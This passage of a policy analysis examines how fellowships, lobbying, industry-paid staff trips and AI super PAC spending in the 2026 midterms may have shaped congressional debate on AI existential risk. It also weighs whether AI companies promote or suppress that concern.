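Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that Horizon's fellows could help write laws in which their funders had an interest. He called this "a conflict of interest" in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. Horizon replied that its program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and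 that it did not screen applicants for ideology.

Horizon's reply addresses whether it instructs its fellows, but a program can affect policy without doing so. People who apply for an AI fellowship probably take the technology more seriously than the average congressional aide, and the training may introduce them to the same small circle of experts. A fellow who drafts questions or suggests witnesses could then change a hearing by turning to those experts. The Office of Technology Assessment used to give committees roughly this kind of help, but Congress itself paid for that office.

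Donors also finance advocacy groups. Leach, who criticizes both the Future of Life Institute and the AI industry, cites a March 2024 Politico article about a $665 million cryptocurrency "war chest" on the safety side. A fund of that size could support campaigning for many years, so it can't be compared directly with a company's annual lobbying spending. Briefings by such groups are harder to trace than fellowships. Bernie Sanders's session in September 2026 with Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, is unusual because the invitation became public beforehand.

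### Company lobbyists and trips for staff

Companies that employ lobbyists must disclose what they spend. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million in one recent year, while Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Those totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so a rise in an AI company's spending may be unrelated to safety rules. For example, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Anthropic had hired three new lobbying firms, one of which mostly represents health care clients.

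Disclosures also don't record what a lobbyist said, so a company's known position is more useful than its spending for understanding the argument about existential risk. IBM is the best-documented example on the skeptical side. It spent $5.6 million on lobbying in 2023, and in 2024 as many as 100 of its executives went to Washington to meet lawmakers about AI, according to Roll Call. IBM wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm, as an alternative to licensing. It also argued that publishing how models work would let many outside developers find dangers that a single company might miss.

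Industry groups also pay for congressional aides to travel. The Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, took House and Senate aides to visit companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) found the trips in congressional gift disclosures.

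*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes another trip, on which a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin, Texas. Some worked for co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung while Congress was preparing to consider a bill that might override state AI laws.

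Such trips give companies hours with the people who draft bills and prepare members' questions. An aide might come back knowing more about how AI works and more inclined to share the companies' view of regulation. But the disclosures can't show whether anyone discussed extinction during a trip, and an aide could learn about loss of control from an AI company as easily as from its critics.

### The AI money in the 2026 elections

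Companies and their investors also spent through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. They spent most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

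The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, as well as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of Anthropic's money went to elections.

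Sledge counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had co-written New York State's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Stan gives slightly higher figures for the race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores, the industry network's main target, lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

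Leading the Future's approach resembled the cryptocurrency industry's in 2024, when companies built a large fund to support allies in both parties and punish opponents. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. If the threat worked, members might avoid proposing safety rules or asking hostile questions. Transcripts would not record what they held back, so a researcher might easily mistake their silence for lack of interest.

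The election results probably made the threat less frightening. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

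These losses are weak evidence that voters wanted action on existential risk. Democrats did well across the country, so many Republicans would have lost anyway, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasized anger about data centers. The advertisements often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

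### Did wealthy donors plant the subject?

People who make this accusation can point to a plausible route from donors to Congress. A foundation worried about AI paid for fellows, some of them worked in Congress, and Congress then began to discuss extinction. Donors with the same view also fund think tanks and campaign groups that can supply witnesses. A member of Congress may believe that several independent sources are warning of the same danger when those sources share a funder.

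Brad Sherman first raised the subject in the House in 2000, before this network existed, so donors can't have introduced it in 2022. But he got little response for more than two decades, which suggests that organized support could make a big difference. The accusation is more plausible if it means that donors helped a neglected idea get attention in Congress.

The funding also doesn't reliably produce agreement. Horizon has placed fellows at Brookings, where the skeptical Turner Lee works. By 2026, members had other reasons to raise the subject, including the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's warning.

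The order of events can help show whether a fellow influenced a member or the member already agreed. If a member talked about superintelligence before the fellow arrived, the fellow didn't cause the original interest. Influence is more likely if the member started soon after the fellow arrived and stopped when the fellow left. But an office that is becoming interested in AI is also more likely to ask for an AI fellow, so the member might have raised the subject anyway. If more offices wanted fellows than Horizon could supply, Horizon could solve this problem by assigning them at random. Researchers could then compare the questions that members with and without fellows asked at hearings a year later.

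Researchers could also look for copied language. A question that repeats the wording of a funded group's memo probably came from the memo, but it might still express what the member believes, since members routinely use other people's words.

### Do companies promote the danger or suppress it?

Critics accuse the companies of talking up the danger because it makes their products sound powerful or leads to rules that suit them. Critics also accuse them of the opposite, keeping the subject out of Congress because it might lead to rules that hurt them.

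The first charge usually rests on Altman's May 2023 request for a licensing agency. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a new competitor can't, so licensing might protect the companies that already lead the market. Officials might also depend on those companies for the expertise to write the rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency serves the industry it was supposed to control. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, advised Congress to ask of every company proposal, "What will it mean for their profits?" (Los Angeles Times, *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help*, 2023).

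Altman tried to answer this objection at the hearing by saying, as Leach quotes him, that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a smaller scale. Leach dismisses this as an appeal to the American dream. Such an exemption would have made a practical difference if Congress had written it into law, though a new company trying to build equally powerful models would still have needed a license.

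OpenAI's later behavior is hard to reconcile with a steady plan to win protection through licensing. Axios contrasted Altman's early support for broad regulation with the company's later efforts to avoid it. By September 2026 OpenAI was backing the Senate talks that, as Gold and Wu reported, critics feared would lead to self-policing. Its public statements fit the cynical explanation that it asks for strict rules when Congress is unlikely to pass them and for mild ones when it might, but they also fit the explanation that its leaders changed their minds about what would work.

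Most company witnesses in the table never raised extinction, even with a national audience, which fits poorly with the claim that executives warn of it to sell AI. Altman gave his 2015 warning before OpenAI existed, and Bengio and Russell were not running AI companies when they warned senators. Executives may still have commercial motives. Anthropic markets itself as a careful developer, so its executives can believe in the danger and also profit from talking about it.

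The evidence for suppression is strongest in IBM's case. Montgomery dismissed existential risk at one of Chuck Schumer's sessions, and the senators then wrote very little about it in their 2024 roadmap. Roll Call suggested that skepticism in the industry was one reason for playing down the danger. But Schumer's group also devoted a forum to doomsday scenarios, where participants disagreed. The senators could have left extinction out because they saw no consensus, regardless of what IBM wanted.

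IBM also had a business reason for its position, because licensing could make it harder to share models openly. Montgomery may still have been sincere, since many researchers with no stake in IBM also consider the danger remote. Altman's refusal to testify at the "Rogue AI" hearing is a clearer case of a company leader avoiding public questions, but the subcommittee discussed loss of control without him.

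The charges that the AI industry promotes the danger and that it hides the danger can both be true, because the companies disagree with one another. In 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides of the same primary. Anyone who treats the industry as a single actor will find evidence for both charges and may wrongly conclude that one motive explains everything.

A better test would compare what each company says in public with what it asks for in private. If an executive warns of extinction at a hearing while the company's lobbyists work to weaken testing requirements, the warning probably serves another purpose. If a company supports rules that would cost it more than its rivals, it is more likely to be sincere. The most useful evidence of suppression would be a committee's draft witness lists and its messages with lobbyists, which could show whether a chair dropped a witness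 or subject after a company complained. Committees rarely publish these, but the Democratic chairs who take over in January 2027 could subpoena the companies' side of the correspondence.
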